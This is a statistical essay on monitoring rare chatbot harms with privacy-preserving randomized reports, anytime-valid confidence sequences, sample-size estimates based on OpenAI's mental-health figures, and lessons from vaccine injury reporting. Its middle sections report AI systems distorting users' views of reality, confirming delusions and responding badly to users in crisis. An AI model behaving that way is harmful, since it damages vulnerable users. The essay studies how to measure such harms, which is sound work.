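Theorem 9 is slightly worse than constant bets at a million reports and better everywhere else in the table. It performs much worse if the collector looks early than if they look late. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) therefore suggest tuning for a smallish sample size. They calculate that, relative to the ideal shrinkage, a range of this type is only about 20% wider at 100 times the sample size it was tuned for than at its best.

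Other sequences eventually shrink faster than Theorem 9's, but they can need a very large number of reports to become narrower. At ε = 2, a formula by Howard and colleagues that shrinks at the best possible rate gives a half-width of 0.28 points after a million reports, and it is still wider than Theorem 9's after 100 million.

The 25% figure makes continuous looking seem cheap partly because Hoeffding's interval is itself cautious. The ordinary interval in the earlier example had a half-width of only 0.084 points, and Theorem 9 would need about 5.7 times as many reports to match it. That factor is the product of three others:

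- 1.25 for replacing Hoeffding's interval with a sequence that shrinks to zero;
- 1.9 for using Hoeffding's guarantee, which holds at every sample size, instead of a normal approximation;
- 2.4 for assuming that the reports vary as much as they possibly could.

In return, the collector's published ranges rarely contradict one another. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, show that someone who keeps recomputing an ordinary 95% interval for a normal mean is certain to produce two that don't overlap. With a 95% confidence sequence, the risk is at most 5%. If a developer and a regulator each ran a 95% sequence on separate groups of users with the same flag rate, there would be at least a 90% chance that their ranges always overlapped.

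### Changing rates and changing privacy together

Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a range for a changing mean with fixed privacy settings, or for a fixed mean with changing settings, "but not both simultaneously", and leave the combination to future work. Allowing both to change is difficult because, when r varies, the number of yeses depends on the average of r_iμ_i, so reports with a higher truth probability get more weight.

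For flags, a more general result by Howard and colleagues seems to solve the problem. The collector corrects each report separately, before averaging:

Y_i = [Z_i − (1 − r_i)/2] / r_i.

Each Y_i has mean μ_i whatever the value of r_i, so the plain average of the Y_i estimates the plain average of the flag rates. A corrected report can take two values, which are 1/r_i apart, and Hoeffding's inequality then allows it a variance of at most 1/(4r_i²). Adding these up gives V_n = Σ 1/(4r_i²), and the half-width is

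√{ (V_n + ρ) log((V_n + ρ)/(α²ρ)) } / n,

where ρ is a tuning constant that plays the role of β. When r is constant, this is the same as Theorem 9.

Suppose a collector receives half a million reports at ε = 2 and then, after a change in the rules, half a million at ε = 1. If the collector tunes ρ for that total, the half-width is about 0.27 points, compared with 0.20 if all the reports had come at ε = 2. The noisier reports contribute most of the width because they count as much as the others. Users could also choose their own privacy settings without biasing the estimate, but they would have to choose before the conversation, because switching to stronger privacy after a harmful exchange would reveal the flag.

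### Using the low variance of the reports

Theorem 9 allows for reports that vary as much as tosses of a fair coin, whose variance is ¼. When flags are rare and ε = 2, about 12% of the reports are yeses, and their variance is about 0.105. The number of reports needed for a given width is proportional to the variance, so a method that adapted to the true variance could reduce that number by a factor of up to about 2.4. The largest possible factor is about 1.3 at ε = 1.1 and about 14 at ε = 4, where fewer than 2% of the reports are yeses.

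Waudby-Smith and colleagues say that such methods can't help when G = 1, because the reports then have the maximum variance whatever the original data are. This holds in their examples, where the data always average ½, but not when flags are rare.

The collector can take advantage of this without any new theory of privacy. It can apply any confidence sequence for the probability q of a yes-or-no event to the reports, then convert both ends of the resulting range with Warner's formula. Since μ rises with q, the converted range covers μ exactly when the original range covers q, so the risk of error stays the same. For example, at ε = 2, a range of 11.85% to 12.15% for the share of yeses becomes −0.09% to 0.30% for the flag rate, and the collector can replace the negative end with zero. Users lose no privacy, because the calculation uses only reports the collector already has.

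One candidate is a construction that Herbert Robbins published in 1970 and Pace and Salvan want statisticians to revive. The collector chooses a set of weights over the possible values of q before seeing any data. After n reports of which s are yeses, the range contains every q for which

q^s (1 − q)^(n − s) ≥ α × (the weighted average of the same expression over all values of q).

The collector drops a value once the reports are 20 times less likely under it than under the weighted average of all values. The range is valid for any positive weights, but its width depends on them. With equal weights on all values from 0 to 1, the half-width after a million reports in the running example is 0.19 points, hardly better than with Theorem 9, because most of the weight goes to values that are impossible or absurd, such as a flag rate of 50%. Chance alone would produce 11.9% yeses. If the collector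 concentrates the weights around that share as tightly as if 125,000 earlier reports had supported it, the half-width falls to about 0.13 points. If that guess is wrong and flags turn out to be common, the range is still valid but much wider.

This use of Robbins's construction assumes a fixed flag rate. For a changing rate, Howard and colleagues give a formula that estimates the variance from the data as they arrive. The table compares this formula with the other options for a million reports at ε = 2, when 12% of the reports are yeses.

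| Method | Can the flag rate change? | Half-width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 8, recommended bets | No | 0.47 |
| Theorem 9, tuned | Yes | 0.20 |
| Robbins, equal weights | No | 0.19 |
| Robbins, weights near the no-flag share | No | 0.13 |
| Howard and colleagues, estimated variance | Yes | 0.185 |
| Chugg and Ramdas, default tuning | Yes | 0.29 |

The sequence in the last row, by Chugg and Ramdas, is designed to adapt to variance, but its width also increases when data are lopsided, and reports that are 12% yes are very lopsided. It was the narrowest of its type in their tests at large samples. For these reports, even with unlimited data, it would be about 12% wider than a comparable sequence that assumed the maximum variance. A collector should therefore simulate the expected reports before choosing a method, and not rely on the label "variance-adaptive".

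Waudby-Smith and colleagues have their own adaptive versions, which build on *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). They multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(Z − ζ) instead of the exponential expression. This makes the game exactly fair, so the gambler no longer pays a fee that assumes the worst-case variance. In their simulations, they spread the money over 30 bet sizes in each direction. The result has no simple formula, so a computer has to test each candidate flag rate, which takes little time.

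### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer may care more about whether an update has raised the flag rate than about the rate itself. Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate their method with an online A/B test, in which a company assigns each user at random to version A or B and compares the outcomes as they arrive. Their procedure hides both each user's outcome and which version that user received.

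With yes-or-no flags and an even split between A and B, the device starts with 1 if the user flagged a conversation with A, 0 if the user flagged one with B, and ½ if there was no flag. It rounds a ½ up or down with a fair coin and then randomizes the result as usual. The average of the original values is ½ plus a quarter of the difference between the two flag rates, so the collector multiplies the estimate of that average by four and subtracts two to get the difference.

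That multiplication also makes the range four times as wide. With a million reports at ε = 2, the half-width for the difference is about 0.80 points, which is far too wide for most comparisons of rare flags. The developer usually knows which version each device runs, so there is no reason to hide it. The collector could then run a separate 97.5% sequence for each version and subtract one range from the other. With half a million reports per version, the half-width for the difference would be about 0.61 points.

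The paper simulates a treatment whose effect changes over time. The average effect among the subjects so far turned from negative to positive at subject 618, and the lower confidence bound rose above zero at subject 1,654. The test detected the positive effect that quickly only because the simulated effect was much larger than any likely difference between two rare flag rates.

### Medians and other quantiles

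An average can hide what happens to the worst-affected users. A monitor might instead track the number of hours a day that only the heaviest 5% of a chatbot's users exceed. *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (Cai, Hu and Wu, 2026) extends private confidence sequences to such quantiles, again with one randomized yes or no per record.

The collector starts with a guess x and asks a device whether its value is at or below x. The device answers by randomized response. If x were the correct quantile at level τ (0.95 in this example), the probability of a yes would be p = rτ + (1 − r)/2. A yes lowers the guess by a step size times 1 − p, and a no raises it by the step size times p, so the guess tends to fall when yeses are more likely than p and rise when they are less likely. The collector then asks the next device about the new guess. The steps get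 smaller over time, and the final estimate is the average of all the guesses.

It is harder to say how accurate the estimate is. The variance of the average, multiplied by the number of reports, approaches

σ² = [1 − r²(2τ − 1)²] / (4r²f²),

where f is the density of the data at the quantile, meaning how tightly people's values cluster there. A collector who never sees the true values can't measure f directly. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by running many chains of guesses in parallel, each with its own devices, and using the spread between the chains to estimate σ². The number of chains grows slowly as reports arrive. Estimating σ² this way costs no extra privacy.

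As with rare flags, the noise matters more at extreme quantiles. At ε = 2, the formula implies that estimating a median takes about 1.7 times as many reports as it would without randomization, the 95th percentile 4.8 times as many, and the 99th percentile 19 times as many.

The guarantee in Cai and colleagues is also weaker than those in Theorems 8 and 9, which hold from the first report, because it is asymptotic. If the collector waits for m reports before publishing, the probability that every later range is correct approaches 95% as m grows, but the theorem doesn't give the m needed to get close to 95%.

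Their simulations are reassuring on this point, since in nearly every setting the share of runs where the range ever missed the true quantile was close to 5% or lower. They ran 2,000 repetitions of up to five million observations each, using both a normal distribution and one with very heavy tails, and truth probabilities as low as 0.25. They discarded the start of each run, about 0.4% of the observations at a truth probability of 0.75 and 4% at 0.25. These results don't provide a guarantee for a specific number of reports. A regulator who needed one could instead fix a threshold in advance, such as four hours a day, and apply Theorem 9 to the share of users above it.

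## OpenAI's October 2025 estimates and the cost of rare harms

The flag rate of about 0.10% in the running example was invented, but it is close to some real figures. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
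|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimated 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two categories.

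OpenAI could make these estimates because it has access to users' conversations. It wrote detailed guides to recognizing each kind of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and ran a detection system over real traffic. It gave no sample size or margin of error. It warned that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people wrongly, as a test for a rare disease does. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who showed no signs of suicidal planning, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.10%. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and said they might "change materially".

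The estimates also measure distress among users rather than harm by the model. They can include someone who was already planning suicide before opening ChatGPT and got a good answer. For real traffic, OpenAI published only relative changes in the model's behaviour. It estimated that an update had cut undesirable responses by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance, but it didn't say how common such responses were before or after.

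The closest OpenAI comes to an absolute figure is a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In that test, 91% of the updated model's responses were acceptable, compared with 77% for its predecessor. Language models graded the responses, according to a system card addendum that OpenAI published with the post. Because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, the 9% failure rate probably overstates the rate in ordinary use.

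### Have the figures been updated?

Platformer hoped for new data within six months or a year. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a higher user count, more than 900 million a week, but no new rates of distress. The company doesn't seem to have published any since.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break the company's harassment policy before any other safeguards step in. To get this figure, OpenAI took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI warns that such estimates sometimes have significant biases.

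*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, comes closer to measuring harm. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude seriously risked distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. In 0.018% (95% interval 0.016% to 0.021%), there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. The researchers think the true rate of such actions is higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

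By contrast, Akpinar and colleagues could not estimate how common their eight behaviours are in real conversations, because outside their test set they checked only replies that the detectors had flagged.

### How many reports does a rate of 0.15% need?

Suppose OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for suicidal planning is right, and an auditor wants to estimate the rate from randomized reports. Each user's device sends one report a week, and the true flag is yes if that week's conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The auditor wants a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 percentage points, enough to tell 0.15% from 0.10% or 0.20%.

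For a single look at a sample size fixed in advance, the normal approximation puts the half-width w at 1.96 standard errors. Solving Warner's variance formula for the number of reports gives

n = (1.96/w)² × [(1/r² − 1)/4 + μ(1 − μ)].

With w = 0.0005, the first factor is about 15.4 million. The sampling term μ(1 − μ) is 0.0015. If the devices sent exact flags, there would be no coin term, and the auditor would need

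15.4 million × 0.0015 ≈ 23,000 flags.

At ε = 2, the coin term is 0.181, about 120 times the sampling term, so the auditor needs

15.4 million × (0.181 + 0.0015) ≈ 2.8 million reports.

The same calculation gives 315,000 reports at ε = 4 and 14 million at ε = 1.

About 4,200 of the users who send those 2.8 million reports have a true flag. If the reports contained exact flags, that count would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 65. The coin flips add noise with a standard deviation of about 710, more than ten times as much.

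These numbers assume a single planned analysis. To check continuously at ε = 2, an auditor would need about 16 million reports using Theorem 9 of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, or about 6 million using Robbins's construction if the auditor concentrated its weights around the right answer beforehand.

### Why ε = 4 is not "nearly non-private" here

Waudby-Smith and colleagues remark that with ε of 4 or more, their intervals are "nearly indistinguishable" from non-private ones. The remark is about Hoeffding's interval, so it doesn't contradict the jump from 23,000 exact flags to 315,000 reports. Randomization widens Hoeffding's interval by a factor of 1/r. At ε = 4, r is 0.964, so the interval is only about 4% wider.

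But Hoeffding's interval is a poor choice for rare events even without privacy, because it assumes a variance of ¼, while a flag with a rate of 0.15% has a variance of about 0.0015. The next table shows how much this matters, and its last column covers a rarer harm discussed below.

| | 0.15% ± 0.05, Hoeffding | 0.15% ± 0.05, normal approximation | 0.015% ± 0.005, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
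| Exact flags | 7.4 million | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| ε = 8 | 7.4 million | 28,000 | 750,000 |
| ε = 4 | 7.9 million | 315,000 | 29 million |
| ε = 2 | 12.7 million | 2.8 million | 280 million |
| ε = 1 | 35 million | 14 million | 1.4 billion |

With Hoeffding's interval, privacy at ε = 4 appears to add little to the number of flags needed, because the auditor was already collecting about 320 times as many as necessary. A method that adapts to the variance avoids that excess, so the increase due to privacy becomes visible. At ε = 4, only 1.8% of reports are false, but with a true rate of 0.15%, false yeses outnumber true ones by about 12 to one.

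The noise matters less as ε grows. The coin term can also be written as e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², which is close to e^(−ε) when ε is large, so it equals the sampling term when e^ε is about 1/μ. For a rate of 0.15%, this happens at ε ≈ 6.5, where the auditor needs twice as many randomized reports as exact flags.

At that point, the reports also stop being very private. A yes report multiplies the odds that the user's flag is real by e^ε. If e^ε is 1/μ, the odds go from μ to about one, so a yes is about as likely to be true as false. For any rare flag, randomized response can come close to the efficiency of exact flags only if a single yes is more likely than not to be true, and few users would accept that for suicidal planning.

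### When the model fails in one conversation in ten

An auditor would care more about how often the model responds badly to users in distress than about how many such users there are. If it responds badly to one tenth of the users who show signs of suicidal planning, the harm rate is 0.015% of weekly users. One tenth is an assumption, but the result is close to the 0.018% of conversations that Sharma and colleagues found for a different harm.

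If the harm is ten times rarer, the confidence interval's half-width must shrink to 0.005 percentage points to keep the same relative precision. The auditor then needs about 230,000 exact flags, ten times as many as before, or 280 million randomized reports at ε = 2, a hundred times as many. The noise from randomization doesn't shrink as the harm gets rarer, so cutting the half-width to a tenth always takes about 100 times as many randomized reports.

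In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues got an interval with a half-width of about 0.0025 percentage points from 1.5 million classified conversations. Matching that precision at ε = 2 would take about 1.1 billion randomized reports.

Comparing two versions of a model is harder still, even for OpenAI, which can classify the conversations itself. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI compared new models with old ones by trying them on samples of real users. Because bad responses were rare and the samples were small, the measurements had "wide error bars", and most of the differences had low statistical confidence.

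Suppose an update cut failures from 0.015% of weekly users to about 0.005%, matching the 65% improvement OpenAI estimated for suicide and self-harm. An auditor with exact flags would need about 82,000 users on each version to have an even chance of a statistically significant result. With randomized reports at ε = 2, the auditor would need about 146 million on each.

### Which deployments are large enough?

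ChatGPT has enough users to measure the rate of distress. It has more than 900 million a week, so 2.8 million reports would come from about 0.3% of them, and the 16 million needed for Theorem 9 would come from under 2%. A chatbot with ten million weekly users could also produce a useful estimate of a 0.15% rate every week at ε = 2, if most of them took part.

ChatGPT has barely enough weekly users to monitor the model's failures. A single planned look at ε = 2 would need reports from about 30% of them. Continuous checking with well-chosen weights would need around 600 million reports, and Theorem 9 would need about 1.6 billion, more than ChatGPT could supply in a week. At ε = 4, a service with 30 million weekly users could do one planned look if nearly all of them took part.

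A smaller service with one million weekly users would need about three weeks to estimate the distress rate at ε = 2 and more than five years to estimate the failure rate. Even these times assume that a second report from the same person is as informative as a report from someone new. A small developer could choose a larger ε, or switch to central differential privacy if its users trust someone to hold the true flags.

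An independent auditor who recruits volunteers would struggle to measure rates this low. A panel of 50,000 people would be large for survey research, but at ε = 2 the half-width of its weekly confidence interval would be about 0.37 percentage points. The auditor couldn't distinguish a rate of 0.15% from zero or from 0.5%. The panel could still help monitor common problems or rule out a disaster in which 1% or 2% of users came to harm.

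### Subgroups

To estimate a 0.15% rate within a subgroup to the same precision, the auditor needs all 2.8 million reports from that subgroup. Some subgroups don't have that many people. Wyoming has about 590,000 residents, and if every one of them sent a report at ε = 2, the half-width for the state would be about 0.11 percentage points.

The overall rate of distress can also rise or fall just because the mix of users has changed, if rates differ between countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reported that ChatGPT's users were becoming more diverse and more spread out around the world.

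The number of reports needed also depends on whether the collector may know who belongs to the group. If reports can be labelled "teenager", the auditor can analyse them separately. If membership is itself sensitive, as with a psychiatric diagnosis, the device has to hide it as well. One way is to set the flag to yes only if the user belongs to the group *and* has something to flag. If the group is 5% of users, a rate of 0.15% within it becomes 0.0075% of all users, and the half-width has to be 20 times smaller too. At ε = 2, the auditor would need about 1.1 billion reports from all users. With labelled reports, 56 million users would include enough members of the group.

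Regulators probably ask about teenagers more than any other subgroup. OpenAI published its first report on them in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers findings about time spent, not distress. Besides the average in the headline, it reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch.

On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT's mode for teenagers, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The test used more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. A test of this size can show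 that a safeguard sometimes fails, which a statistical monitor might take months to detect, but it can't measure how often the safeguard fails for real teenagers.

Harm rates can be easier to measure by subgroup when a problem is concentrated in one of them. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the total. At a rate of 8%, an auditor needs only about 10,000 reports at ε = 2 for a half-width of one percentage point. However, the collector would learn from the subgroup label that the user had been talking about relationships. Users also rated these risky conversations more highly than average, so a "harmful" button would probably miss many of them.

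### Several harms at once

OpenAI tracked three kinds of distress, and a regulator might want a separate bound for each. The methods of Waudby-Smith and colleagues estimate one number at a time. When a problem requires two averages from the same people, they suggest giving each average half of α and half of ε. Two reports about the same user reveal more than one report would, so ε has to be split between them.

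Dividing ε among categories greatly increases the number of users needed. With three categories and a total ε of 2, each report gets ε = 0.67. To estimate a rate of 0.15% in each category with a half-width of 0.05 percentage points, the auditor would need about 50 million users, compared with 2.8 million for one category.

A design that needs fewer reports assigns each device at random to one category and has it report only on that category, with the full ε = 2. The assignment doesn't depend on the user's conversations, so the collector can know it. Each category then needs about 4.2 million reports, or 12.6 million in total. The advantage grows with the number of categories. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 on 13 kinds of harmful output. To cover 13 harms, each with a rate of 0.15%, random assignment would need about 79 million users, while splitting ε would need about 1.4 billion.

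The least demanding option is a single flag for any of the harms, which needs no split. The auditor would learn less from it, and couldn't add up OpenAI's figures to get a comparable rate. The three user rates sum to 0.37%, but OpenAI noted that some users appear in more than one category, so the combined rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

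## Vaccine injury reports and the gap between flags and harms

The sample sizes so far are for estimating the flag rate. More reports make that estimate more precise, but the flag rate can still differ from the harm rate because some harmed users never flag anything and some unharmed users do. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because they learn of many side effects only when a patient, doctor or manufacturer reports one. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* describes the main weaknesses of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US government's database of such reports. Most side effects never reach it, people are more likely to report serious ones than mild ones, and it accepts every report, with no check on whether the vaccine was the cause.

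*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what we can still learn from a database like this with an anytime-valid test. A voluntary report is an exact flag because no device randomizes it. Only people with something to report send one.

### Comparing shares of reports with shares of the population

The test is meant to identify groups that send more than their share of the reports. Group G's share of the eligible population is p_G, for example the share of vaccinated people who are men aged 18 to 29. The collector has to know this share from another source. The probability that a report comes from the group is q_G. The collector chooses an overrepresentation factor k and tests whether q_G is more than k times p_G.

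A group can be overrepresented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define a *report-to-incidence ratio*, the rate of reports divided by the rate of harms. Bayes' rule then gives

q_G/p_G = (relative risk of G) × (ratio for G)/(ratio for the whole population),

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Suppose the collector assumes that no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 1.25 times the population's. A group that sends at least 1.75 times its share of reports must then suffer harm at 1.4 times the average rate or more. The reports themselves can't confirm the assumption.

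The test is another betting game. For each group, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from that group. Each report multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(I − k p_G),

where I is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1. If the group is 10% of the population and k = 2, a bet of λ = 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.8 when a report comes from the group and by 0.8 when it doesn't. As long as the group sends no more than 20% of the reports, the game never favours the gambler, so Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false alarm. An algorithm borrowed from research on investment portfolios adjusts λ after each report.

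The collector runs one game per group, and the groups can overlap. With m groups, the collector raises an alarm only when the wealth in a game reaches m/α instead of 1/α, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at α. The number of reports needed grows much more slowly than the threshold, because wealth grows exponentially when a group is overrepresented. If the group in the example sends 40% of the reports, the gambler needs about 23 reports to reach 10 dollars, the threshold for one group at α = 0.1, and about 56 to reach 290 dollars, the threshold for 29 groups.

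### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

COVID-19 vaccines carry a small risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Doctors first noticed it in individual patients, and researchers later identified the most affected group from databases of reports. Dai and colleagues ran their test on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they arrived. They defined 29 groups by age and sex, set α at 0.1 and took the population shares from government figures on vaccine coverage. Those figures gave age and sex separately, so they multiplied the two shares to estimate the share for each combination.

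With k = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising k to 3 delayed the first alarm only until the 80th report, on 5 April. The order of the reports matters somewhat. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the test raised an alarm by the hundredth report in about 80 of the shuffles.

The speed is impressive, but someone had to suspect myocarditis before filtering the database for it. The paper assumes that the early case studies would have raised that suspicion. The test also treats the population shares as constant, although the mix of vaccinated people was changing quickly in early 2021.

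Choosing k = 2 also assumes that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. If doctors who had read about myocarditis in young men became three times as likely to report it in them, the group could cross the threshold with no extra risk. Later studies confirmed that the risk to young men was real.

### Mortgage refusals and people who report without cause

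The second experiment shows what happens when many reports don't correspond to the harm in question. Journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 refused applications at three large lenders and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No database of reports on these refusals existed, so they simulated reports under three assumptions about who would complain. They used 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

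The table shows the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings. "True risk" is the relative risk of the first group the test flagged.

| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed, k = 1.2 | True risk | Reports needed, k = 1.8 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

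When most of the complaints came from people the lender had good reason to refuse, the alarm came sooner and flagged a group that was, if anything, less badly treated. A faster test with only an approximate guarantee did much worse in one setting, where k = 1.6 and most complaints were unjustified. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, which is hardly any excess harm.

The betting test's results are better than its guarantee. In the last row of the table, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. A collector who allowed for that could infer from an alarm at k = 1.8 only that the relative risk was at least 0.67, so the alarm would not show that the group's risk was above average. The 10% limit on false alarms applies to whether a group is overrepresented among the reports, not to whether the reports reflect harm.

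### Randomizing the group label

These tests use each reporter's true age, sex or race. If the device instead randomized a yes-or-no group-membership label with truth probability r, the chance of a "yes" would be r q_G + (1 − r)/2. The collector would bet against r k p_G + (1 − r)/2 instead of k p_G. The test would remain valid but take longer, needing about 106 reports at ε = 2 instead of 56 in the earlier example.

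That hides only whether a reporter belongs to one group. To hide membership in all 29 groups in the vaccine study, the device would have to randomize among the 18 combinations of two sexes and nine age bands. At ε = 2, the truth probability would then be only 0.26, and the test would need about 400 reports.

Four hundred is still far fewer than the numbers in the previous section, because the scheme doesn't hide the flag. Hiding it too would require every device to send a randomized report. Suppose the overall flag rate is 0.1% and the group's is 0.4%. Even if the collector knows exactly who belongs to the group, it needs about a million reports from members at ε = 2 before Theorem 9 can separate 0.4% from the threshold of 0.2%. Hiding both the flag and the label takes far more reports, as the earlier calculation for sensitive subgroups showed.

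Randomizing the label also doesn't correct for differences in how readily groups report. If one group complains twice as often about the same treatment, that difference remains after the collector subtracts the noise it added. People in a stigmatized group might report more once the label was hidden, which would change their report-to-incidence ratio by an unknown amount.

### From the flag rate to the harm rate

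The same reasoning applies to a single rate for all users. Let s be the chance that someone flags a harmful conversation and f the chance that someone flags a harmless one. A share h of conversations are harmful and 1 − h are harmless, so the flag rate is

μ = s·h + f(1 − h).

Dai and colleagues prove a version of this formula for each group, with s and f expressed relative to the average reporting rate. If s is larger than f, solving for the harm rate gives

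h = (μ − f)/(s − f).

Suppose h = 0.05%, s = 10% and f = 0.1%. Out of a million conversations, 500 are harmful and users flag 50 of them. The other 999,500 are harmless and users flag about 1,000 of those. The flag rate is therefore about 0.105%, close to the rate in the running example, and about 95% of the flags are false. Users can send false flags without lying, for example because they disliked an answer, misunderstood it or tapped the wrong button.

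Now suppose the collector knows the flag rate exactly, but knows only that s is at least 10% and nothing about f. The harm rate is highest if no flags are false and s is exactly 10%, which gives

h ≤ 0.105%/0.10 = 1.05%.

That is 21 times the true rate. The lower bound is zero, because every flag could be false.

More reports can't narrow this range. With a million reports at ε = 2, the upper confidence bound for the flag rate would be about 0.30%, so the bound for the harm rate would be about 3%. Unlimited reports would lower the harm bound only to 1.05%. If the collector treated flags as harms, the published range would narrow toward 0.105% and exclude the true harm rate of 0.05%. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues simulated this kind of failure in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022), using a hidden factor that made people more likely both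 to receive a treatment and to fall ill. The treatment had no effect, but as the sample grew, the confidence interval narrowed around a harmful effect.

Trends in the flag rate can mislead too. If a news story about dangerous chatbots doubled f, the flag rate would almost double, to about 0.205%, even if the model hadn't changed. If the harm rate doubled instead, the flag rate would rise only to about 0.110%. At ε = 2, the collector would need about 280 million reports to get a half-width as small as this second increase.

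### How often do people report?

Even for severe illnesses, s varies widely. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) cites earlier estimates that VAERS captured 47% of cases of a bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccination and 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* reports that the same researchers found a range of 12% to 64% across vaccines for Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. This second study, from Spain's Valencia region, found that doctors and patients had reported only 27.5% of the cases that followed COVID-19 vaccination. Reporting differed sharply between types of vaccine, possibly because one type had received more public attention.

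Chatbot users can flag an answer with one tap, but they rarely do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. These developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. A language model classified about 7% of turns as negative in tone, based on the developers' messages. Even if every click had been a thumbs down on a negative turn, the developers would have flagged fewer than one in ten of those turns. That makes 10% a reasonable guess for s, although a coding error is very different from a harmful conversation about someone's health.

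Silence can also mean that the user is happy. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often end the conversation without comment. Users give much more feedback in their own words than through buttons. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found written feedback in 454 of 1,000 longer conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another. Finding this feedback requires reading the text, so a private monitor would need a classifier on the device that recognizes complaints.

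People who click feedback buttons differ from typical users. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons for writing a comment. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, the most common explanation was that they didn't know they could. The sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users, then or now, but the results suggest that a feedback button mostly collects complaints about performance.

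Jessica Dai's later study with other colleagues, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), shows how a few people can dominate reports about AI systems. It examined feedback on software that writes up doctors' appointments at a large US hospital system. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 of the 470 doctors, and one doctor wrote 151 of them. Missing details about sleep disorders made up 17% of the safety complaints, apparently because one sleep specialist complained a lot. A test for overrepresentation by specialty might well have singled out sleep medicine. The researchers also point out that a doctor who sends no feedback may still have safety concerns, because many doctors probably correct the note without reporting the problem.

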